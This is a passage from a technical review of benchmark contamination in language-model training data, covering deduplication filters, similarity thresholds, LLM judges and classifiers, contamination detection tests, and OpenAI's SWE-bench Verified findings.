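| Claude Opus 4.5 (full pipeline) | 9 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash, which estimates word overlap, plus 13-grams | 1 | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | – | – | 0.21% |
| UniXcoder embeddings, cosine of 0.80 or more | – | – | 0.20% |
| All combined | 125 | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures are low partly because the audit defined duplicates broadly. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems share only an algorithm, which no word filter can be expected to detect. Even if all 125 removed pairs were among the remaining 423 or so, the filters together would have caught only about 30% of those. The audit classified about 176 pairs as nearly verbatim, so at least 51 of these got past every filter.

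The test is also limited because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the corpus, so it measures how well the filters catch duplicates that an earlier filter missed. For example, if a corpus has 1,000 duplicates and a 13-gram filter deletes 900 of them, the same filter tested on the remaining 100 would remove none, even though it caught 90% of the original duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues reran Olmo 3's filtering pipeline and still found 67 CodeForces pairs, so the earlier filtering for CodeForces must have been incomplete. The developers may not have filtered for CodeForces at all, or may have skipped some of the datasets.

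UniXcoder with a threshold of 0.80 can't retrieve the MBPP duplicates, but the audit had found the same duplicates with a different embedding model. The UniXcoder result is therefore weak evidence about embedding filters in general.

### The case for 8-grams

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared full-text, n-gram and embedding matching for Tülu 3, a family of open post-trained models with public training data. They rejected embeddings because they found it "difficult to distinguish mere distributional similarity from actual paraphrasing". N-gram matching also caught some altered copies, such as maths problems in which only the numbers differed.

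Their filter compares prompts only, because developers often have a language model write new responses for an existing dataset. A token in a test item counts as matched if it is part of an 8-gram that also occurs in the training example. The filter flags the pair if more than half of the test item's tokens match that one example.

Under this rule, the filter still flags a copy of Janet's question if someone changes all four numbers in it, though it would miss the reworded version. With the numbers changed, the unchanged stretches are 3, 5, 13, 10 and 17 words long. The last three are long enough to contain an 8-gram, so 40 of the 52 words match, or 77%.

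The rule also depends on how far apart the numbers are. If a 50-word problem has six evenly spaced numbers and someone changes them all, the stretches between them are only six or seven words long, too short to contain an 8-gram, so the match falls to zero.

Weerawardhena and colleagues later searched the finished Tülu 3 fine-tuning data for benchmark items. Their n-gram check used the same 8-gram rule as the filtering, so its low counts are to be expected. The table gives the share of each benchmark's items that each method flagged.

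| Benchmark | 8-grams | Cosine similarity | Similarity, confirmed by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.15% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| MATH | 0.30% | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| MMLU | 0.75% | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0% | 28.8% | 2.8% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |

The Tülu 3 team was right that similarity alone is a poor filter. On GSM8K, the judge confirmed a match for only about one in 19 of the flagged questions, but that was nearly 30 times as many questions as 8-gram matching found. On HumanEval, 8-gram matching found nothing, while the judge confirmed matches for 76 of the 164 problems. Some of these matches are probably common exercises and not leaks, but the results show that an 8-gram filter can leave a lot of equivalent material in the training data.

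### Turning the search into a filter

An audit finds the closest training passages to each test item. A filter has to decide about each training passage x, so it looks for the closest item in the benchmark B and applies a threshold τ:

$$\text{delete } x\ \text{ if }\ \max_{t\in B}\cos(t,x)\geq\tau$$

The filter has to return every passage above the similarity threshold, or the developer has to repeat the search and deletion until none remain. If a corpus contains 500 copies of a leaked question, deleting only the top 100 matches for that question leaves 400 copies.

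A filter has to cover the whole corpus, because it would miss any copy outside a sample. Embedding all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take roughly 38,000 GPU-hours with the audit's embedding model, while the post-training data would take only about 6.5 at the same speed. An embedding filter is therefore practical for post-training data, where a leak is also likely to have more effect. For pretraining data, a developer might reasonably use n-gram matching instead.

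### What a threshold deletes

The passages above a similarity threshold are a mixture of duplicates, useful practice material and noise. One of Weerawardhena and colleagues' matches is practice material. The test item asks what security problem a developer might cause by comparing two strings with "==". The training example, with a similarity above 0.75, explains the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript, which is useful background but doesn't contain the question. Noise includes pages that score high because of a shared template or format, and deleting them does almost no harm.

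In a hypothetical dataset of a million training examples, 2,500 are duplicates of a coding benchmark's items and 40,000 are other useful coding exercises.

| Filter | Duplicates deleted | Practice material deleted | Noise deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.80 or more | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Cosine of 0.70 or more | 1,700 | 3,250 | 1,050 |
| Cosine of 0.60 or more | 2,300 | 18,250 | 15,450 |
| Cosine of 0.60 or more, then a judge | 1,955 | 137 | 116 |

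A threshold of 0.80 deletes few useful exercises but leaves 72% of the duplicates. At 0.60, the filter deletes 92% of the duplicates, along with nearly half of the useful exercises. The last row shows the effect of adding a judge that recognises 85% of the duplicates and mistakes 0.75% of everything else for duplicates. This deletes more duplicates than the 0.70 threshold does, and only 253 other examples instead of 4,300. But the judge has to read at least 36,000 pairs. Its mistakes would also probably affect practice material more than noise, because practice material is harder to tell from a duplicate.

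### Judges, cut-offs and trained classifiers

Weerawardhena and colleagues use a similarity band followed by an LLM judge, similar to the method in the last row of the table. They ran the judge on only some of the matches, which is enough for an audit, but filtering requires a decision on every match.

Fan and colleagues applied a plain similarity cut-off of 0.85, alongside exact and 5-gram matching, to a validation set instead of the training data. Their system rewards a model for producing synthetic examples that help with the validation questions, so a test item among those questions would steer the synthetic data towards the test. A cut-off without a judge makes sense here because losing a few harmless validation questions matters little.

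The similarity check gave every benchmark a contamination score, presumably the share of items affected, of 0.009 or less. Exact matching gave a score of 0.000 for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. This is puzzling because Fan and colleagues say that their medical validation set is the official MedQA test split, and they also evaluate their models on MedQA. The final evaluation may have used other MedQA questions, or the scores may describe the validation set after filtering.

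A third option is to train a smaller model to classify pairs in place of the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two such classifiers, one built on gpt-oss-20b for CodeForces and one on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct for MBPP. On held-out pairs, both had a precision of about 97%, and recall was 84% for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP.

The precision would be lower in real use, because a quarter of the held-out pairs were duplicates. The CodeForces classifier wrongly accepted 3 of 384 non-duplicates, or 0.78%. If that rate and the recall stay the same, its precision depends on the share of duplicates as follows:

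| Share of pairs that are duplicates | Precision |
|---|---|
| 25% (held-out pairs) | 97% |
| 9% (training pairs) | 91% |
| 0.5% (roughly the share the audit confirmed) | 35% |

These estimates are rough because three errors are too few to measure the error rate well. But even a precision of 35% can be good enough for a filter. The classifier would wrongly accept about 1,800 of 234,000 CodeForces matches. Counting these would make an audit badly wrong, but deleting 1,800 harmless texts from a corpus of 350 million would make little difference to a developer.

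Spiesberger and colleagues recommend releasing a small open model of this kind to replace similarity thresholds, and they recommend that developers report how many duplicates it finds. Their own classifiers are a first step, but each was trained on pairs for a single coding benchmark. A developer would need to test them on new labels before using them for, say, medical questions.

### How much to delete around a match

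The developer also has to decide how much text to delete with each match. Weerawardhena and colleagues found the test question "When are hops added to the brewing process?" word for word in a training prompt, where it was a worked example for a question about the world record for remembering digits of pi. Deleting the whole training example would also remove the pi question, while deleting only the brewing question would leave the prompt without its worked example. If the dataset has many similar training examples, deleting the whole one is simpler and loses little useful data.

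Lambert and colleagues considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the items in any of their benchmarks. They dropped the whole dataset if they had reserved that benchmark for the final evaluation. If they had used the benchmark during development, they dropped the dataset only when doing so didn't significantly hurt the model's performance. Otherwise they removed only the matching examples, which made up 0.7% to 11.3% of the datasets they cleaned.

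This rule limits the damage to the model, but it can lead developers to keep a contaminated dataset. Leaked questions can raise benchmark scores, so dropping a dataset full of them may lower the scores because the leak is gone. The developers then remove only the word-for-word matches, and any reworded test items stay in.

### Does removal change the scores?

Lambert and colleagues report that repeated rounds of decontamination caused "small drops in performance" in Llama 3.1 8B models trained on successive versions of their data. The models may have lost memorised answers, useful training examples, or both. Chance may also have contributed, since scores vary with the random seed. The average score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five seeds for the final 8B version, and from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds for the 70B version. A small drop between two single runs is therefore hard to attribute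 to decontamination.

Another of their experiments shows how much a filter could lower scores if it deleted too much practice material. Without any of the maths-specific data, which made up roughly a third of the training examples, the 8B model's score fell from 76.2 to 64.1 on GSM8K and from 31.5 to 23.5 on MATH. No sensible threshold would delete all of that data. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training on only the closest non-duplicates gave no clear gain, so losing a small amount of practice material close to each test item probably does little harm.

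A developer can instead remove the matched items from the benchmark. In the *IronLLM* report, Yang and colleagues compared their model's scores on the original and cleaned benchmarks. Most scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly. Yang and colleagues concluded that contamination had a limited impact.

That is a fair reading for someone who wants a rough idea of the model's ability, but 2.5 points can matter in a close comparison. The base version of IronLLM leads the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B by 1.2 points on MMLU and 1.9 on GSM8K. Testing whether such a lead holds would require scoring both models on the same cleaned questions. The comparison between flagged and clean items also has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere.

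Retraining avoids these problems, as in the CLIP experiments that removed the closest images. For a language model, the developer could train one version on the full data, one on the filtered data, and one on data with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed from the same sources. The third version shows how much of any drop comes from having less data. Training each version with several seeds would show whether the remaining difference is larger than chance. Even then, the filtered model could do worse because it lost examples that teach the skill being tested, so the developer should also test the models on new questions of the same kind. If the filtered model does worse on the benchmark but equally well on the new questions, the filter probably removed an unfair advantage rather than a useful skill.

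## Leaks that a similarity search misses

Audits miss some duplicates because the auditor searched only a sample, the embedding model matched a translation poorly, or the judge made a mistake. More computing power or better models can reduce these misses, but they can't help if the auditor has no access to the corpus, the leaked text doesn't resemble the test item, or the training material was never a fixed text.

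### Closed training data

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2024, none of the developers of the top ten models on a public leaderboard had disclosed the training data. Independent similarity audits therefore cover only open models such as Olmo 3.

Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's, because some are much larger and because developers now often use models to reword text on a large scale. Such reworded text is relatively rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Both reasons are plausible, but developers of closed models may also use better filters than they have published. The results for Olmo 3 are a good reason to suspect contamination in other models, but they don't measure how contaminated those models are.

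Contamination in a closed model can show up as a lower score on new questions of the same kind. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems that match GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models had little or no gap. A gap does not prove memorisation, since the new problems may be harder in a way the matching missed, or a model may have adapted to GSM8K's style.

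### Leaks that do not resemble the item

Coding benchmarks show how an answer can leak without the question. A task in SWE-bench gives the model a bug report and the code from before the fix, and the model has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, so later versions of those projects contain the fixes. A developer who trains on a recent copy of Django, a web framework, also trains on solutions to the Django tasks, even if the data doesn't include the benchmark itself.

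One bug report is about Django's login code querying the database when the username is missing. The fix adds two lines that stop the function early if the username or password is missing. A search with the bug report may not rank the file containing this function highly, because the report is a sentence of English and the file is long and written in code. A search with the whole file would find it, but the old and new versions differ by only two lines and have almost the same embedding, so the similarity score can't show whether the training data contains the fixed version.

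An exact search for the new line can show whether the training data contains it. The line has only 40 characters, so a 50-character check would have to include some of the neighbouring code. The date of the repository copy is often enough to tell, because any copy of the main code made after the fix should include the line.

Discussions of a benchmark can also reveal answers. Suppose a forum post says that the answer key for question 212 is wrong and should be C. A model could learn the answer from this, but the post's embedding would be far from the question's. The sign of such a leak would be that the model gives details it couldn't have worked out from the question, even though the test item has no close neighbour. An auditor can catch more of these leaks by also searching the training data for the solution, the hidden tests, the source page, and the benchmark's name and item numbers.

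### Training without a fixed text

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions to problems the developer supplies, and training makes the successful ones more likely. An auditor can search the stored problems, which is how Spiesberger and colleagues found the ZebraLogic puzzles. But there may be nothing to search if a program generates new problems during training, or if nobody saves the model's solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues say their audit doesn't cover data from reinforcement-learning environments.

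A coding environment used in training could consist of old versions of Django and their tests. A model could then practise SWE-bench tasks even if no training file contained the benchmark's descriptions. The developer can save the generated problems and solutions, or a random sample of them, and search those. Outsiders can't, because they have only the finished model.

Reinforcement learning also leaves weaker traces in the model. Pretraining and training on worked examples directly raise the probability of the training text, so many tests look for text that the model gives an unusually high probability. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, however the model words the solution. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added half of the problems from each of two AIME maths competitions to a reinforcement-learning dataset, and ran similar experiments with logic puzzles (*Detecting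 Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*). Existing tests performed close to chance at identifying which problems the model had trained on.

Their alternative, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model down to one way of solving a problem:

1. The model solves the problem, and the auditor records its uncertainty (entropy) at each token.
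2. The auditor shows the model its solution and asks for a different one.
3. The auditor compares the two sequences of uncertainties, E₁ and E₂, after padding the shorter one with zeros.

$$\text{score}=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\text{length of the shorter}}{\text{length of the longer}}$$

If the cosine is 0.9 and the solutions have 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 400/500 = 0.72. A high score suggests that the model couldn't move away from its first approach, perhaps because it trained on the problem. Self-Critique clearly outperformed the older tests, but it requires the model's token probabilities as well as its text.

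*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal vectors instead. It blanks out key information in a question and in reworded versions of it, then measures, among other things, how far the vectors move for the original compared with the reworded versions. For one model, this separated 30 training problems from 30 problems of the 2026 AIME with an AUC of 0.80. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. The two groups also came from different sources, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of problem rather than whether the model trained on it.

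### Exact search over web text

When the training data is secret, an outsider can still check whether test items are on the public web. *Infini-gram mini* does this for 46 TB of text with an index 44% the size of the text. Building it took 50 days on one machine without GPUs. At the speed of the Olmo 3 audit, embedding the same text would take about 68,000 GPU-hours, and the vectors would fill about 500 TB.

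A long verbatim match is also firmer evidence than a high cosine similarity, because anyone can read it and see that the text is the same. For 27.7% of the MMLU questions tested, the search found at least 80% of the question's substrings in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages. An LLM judge examined the matches for all the benchmarks and found the correct answer in the benchmark's own format in 82.6% of them, and no answer in 10.9%. The judge read only about 400 characters on either side of a match, so it may have missed answers further away.

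Crawl dates also help. None of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 reached the 80% level in DCLM-baseline, whose text ends in 2022, but three did in a January 2025 crawl.

A match in a web crawl shows that a developer could have collected the item, but the item may have been filtered out before training. Finding no match is also weak evidence, because a single changed capital letter can prevent an exact match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that tolerates small differences in wording and still works on trillions of tokens. It lists 36 matches that exact search had missed, several of which were classified as semantic contamination in a manual check. Such a search is useful, but it still depends on the two texts having a similar sequence of words.

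### Tests that need only the model

Ravaut and colleagues sort tests for closed training data by the access they require: the model's weights, its token probabilities or just its text.

The simplest test is to give the model the start of a benchmark item and check whether it can complete it. ERNIE-5.5's recitation of HumanEval is convincing evidence that it trained on the benchmark. Failure to complete an item is only weak evidence that the model never saw it, because models often have to train on a text several times before they can reproduce it.

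Another test uses the order of the benchmark's items. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders. The auditor calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its original order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the original order gets the highest probability, the p-value is 1/100. This is strong statistical evidence that the file leaked as a whole, but, as Braun points out, the test can't detect items that leaked one at a time, in reworded form or in a different layout. It also fails if the order isn't arbitrary, for instance if the questions get harder.

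Other tests try to decide whether a model trained on a particular text. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, identified eight assumptions behind such tests, and checked three of them: that models give training texts a higher probability, memorise their tokens, and are more certain about how those texts continue. On pretraining data for Pythia and OLMo 2, the average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, depending on the type of text. Some fine-tuning data was much easier to detect, with an AUC of up to 0.99 for one medical dataset.

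An AUC of 0.52 is useless for judging a single item, but a large enough benchmark can distinguish it from chance. It is less than one standard error above chance with 164 items in each group, the size of HumanEval, and about 3.5 standard errors above with 5,000 in each group.

Testing a detection method on text the model trained on and text it didn't works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. WikiMIA, a popular test set for these methods, compares older Wikipedia text with newer text. Braun separated the two groups with 86% accuracy using a classifier that never queried the model under test. A detection method can therefore score well on WikiMIA by recognising newer topics.

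Braun's own method, from August 2026, trains simple classifiers to tell benchmark items from unseen ones by the model's internal activations at each layer. It then subtracts an estimate of how well the classifiers could do using only differences in the text. The method requires the model's weights and a closely matched reference set twice the size of the benchmark sample. Few benchmarks have such a set.

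Even with a suitable reference set, the method found no reliable sign of contamination in a model trained on 50 copies of items from the PIQA benchmark. With seven copies, one result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty of the subtracted estimate. For now, a negative result from this method is not good evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

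### The SWE-bench Verified case

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that experienced engineers checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped publishing scores on the benchmark that February because of faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI found the contamination in models from three companies without searching their training data.

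The first clue to a leak was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. This information is in Django's release notes, which a similarity search with the task description would probably have missed.

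OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the task description, the correct fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. Another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

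The published examples differ in strength as evidence. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line login fix from a task number and part of the description. Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and fix of another Django task from only the task number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and some code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But those lines were already in the library and the fix deleted them, so this example mainly shows that Claude had trained on Astropy's code. The other two examples don't prove that the benchmark file leaked either. The task numbers match those of the original code changes on GitHub, so the models could have learned the descriptions and fixes there.

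OpenAI's account establishes that all three models had trained on some of the relevant material, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce or how much this raised its score.

Model developers could search their own training data for leaks. A similarity search could find reworded bug reports, discussions of the fixes and copies of the tasks, and show at which stage of training they entered. The developers would have to search for the fixes and tests as well as the task descriptions, and use an exact search to identify the fixed versions of files.

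Searching for the descriptions alone could be very misleading, because it makes the benchmark look almost uncontaminated. *Infini-gram mini* found at most one of the 500 descriptions largely verbatim in each of the four web collections for which it gives results, and the match it shows contains no answer.

The same questioning found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

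### Which check to use

| Situation | Suitable check | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data available | Similarity search with a judge, plus exact search for answers | The data contains an equivalent task or the answer | No match in the text searched; indirect leaks remain possible |
| Training data secret, benchmark public | Exact search of web crawls | The developer could have collected the item | No verbatim copy in those crawls |
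| Only the model's text available | Ask it to complete items or recall unstated details | It probably trained on the item or its source | Very little, since models can't recite most training text |
| Token probabilities available, item order arbitrary | Compare the original order with random ones | The benchmark file probably leaked as a whole | Single or reworded items may still have leaked |
| Possible leak in reinforcement learning | Search saved problems and solutions; otherwise Self-Critique | A match is direct evidence; a high Self-Critique score is only a hint | Unsaved material may still contain the item |
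| Weights and a matched reference set available | Compare internal activations | The model may have trained on the items | Almost nothing at present |
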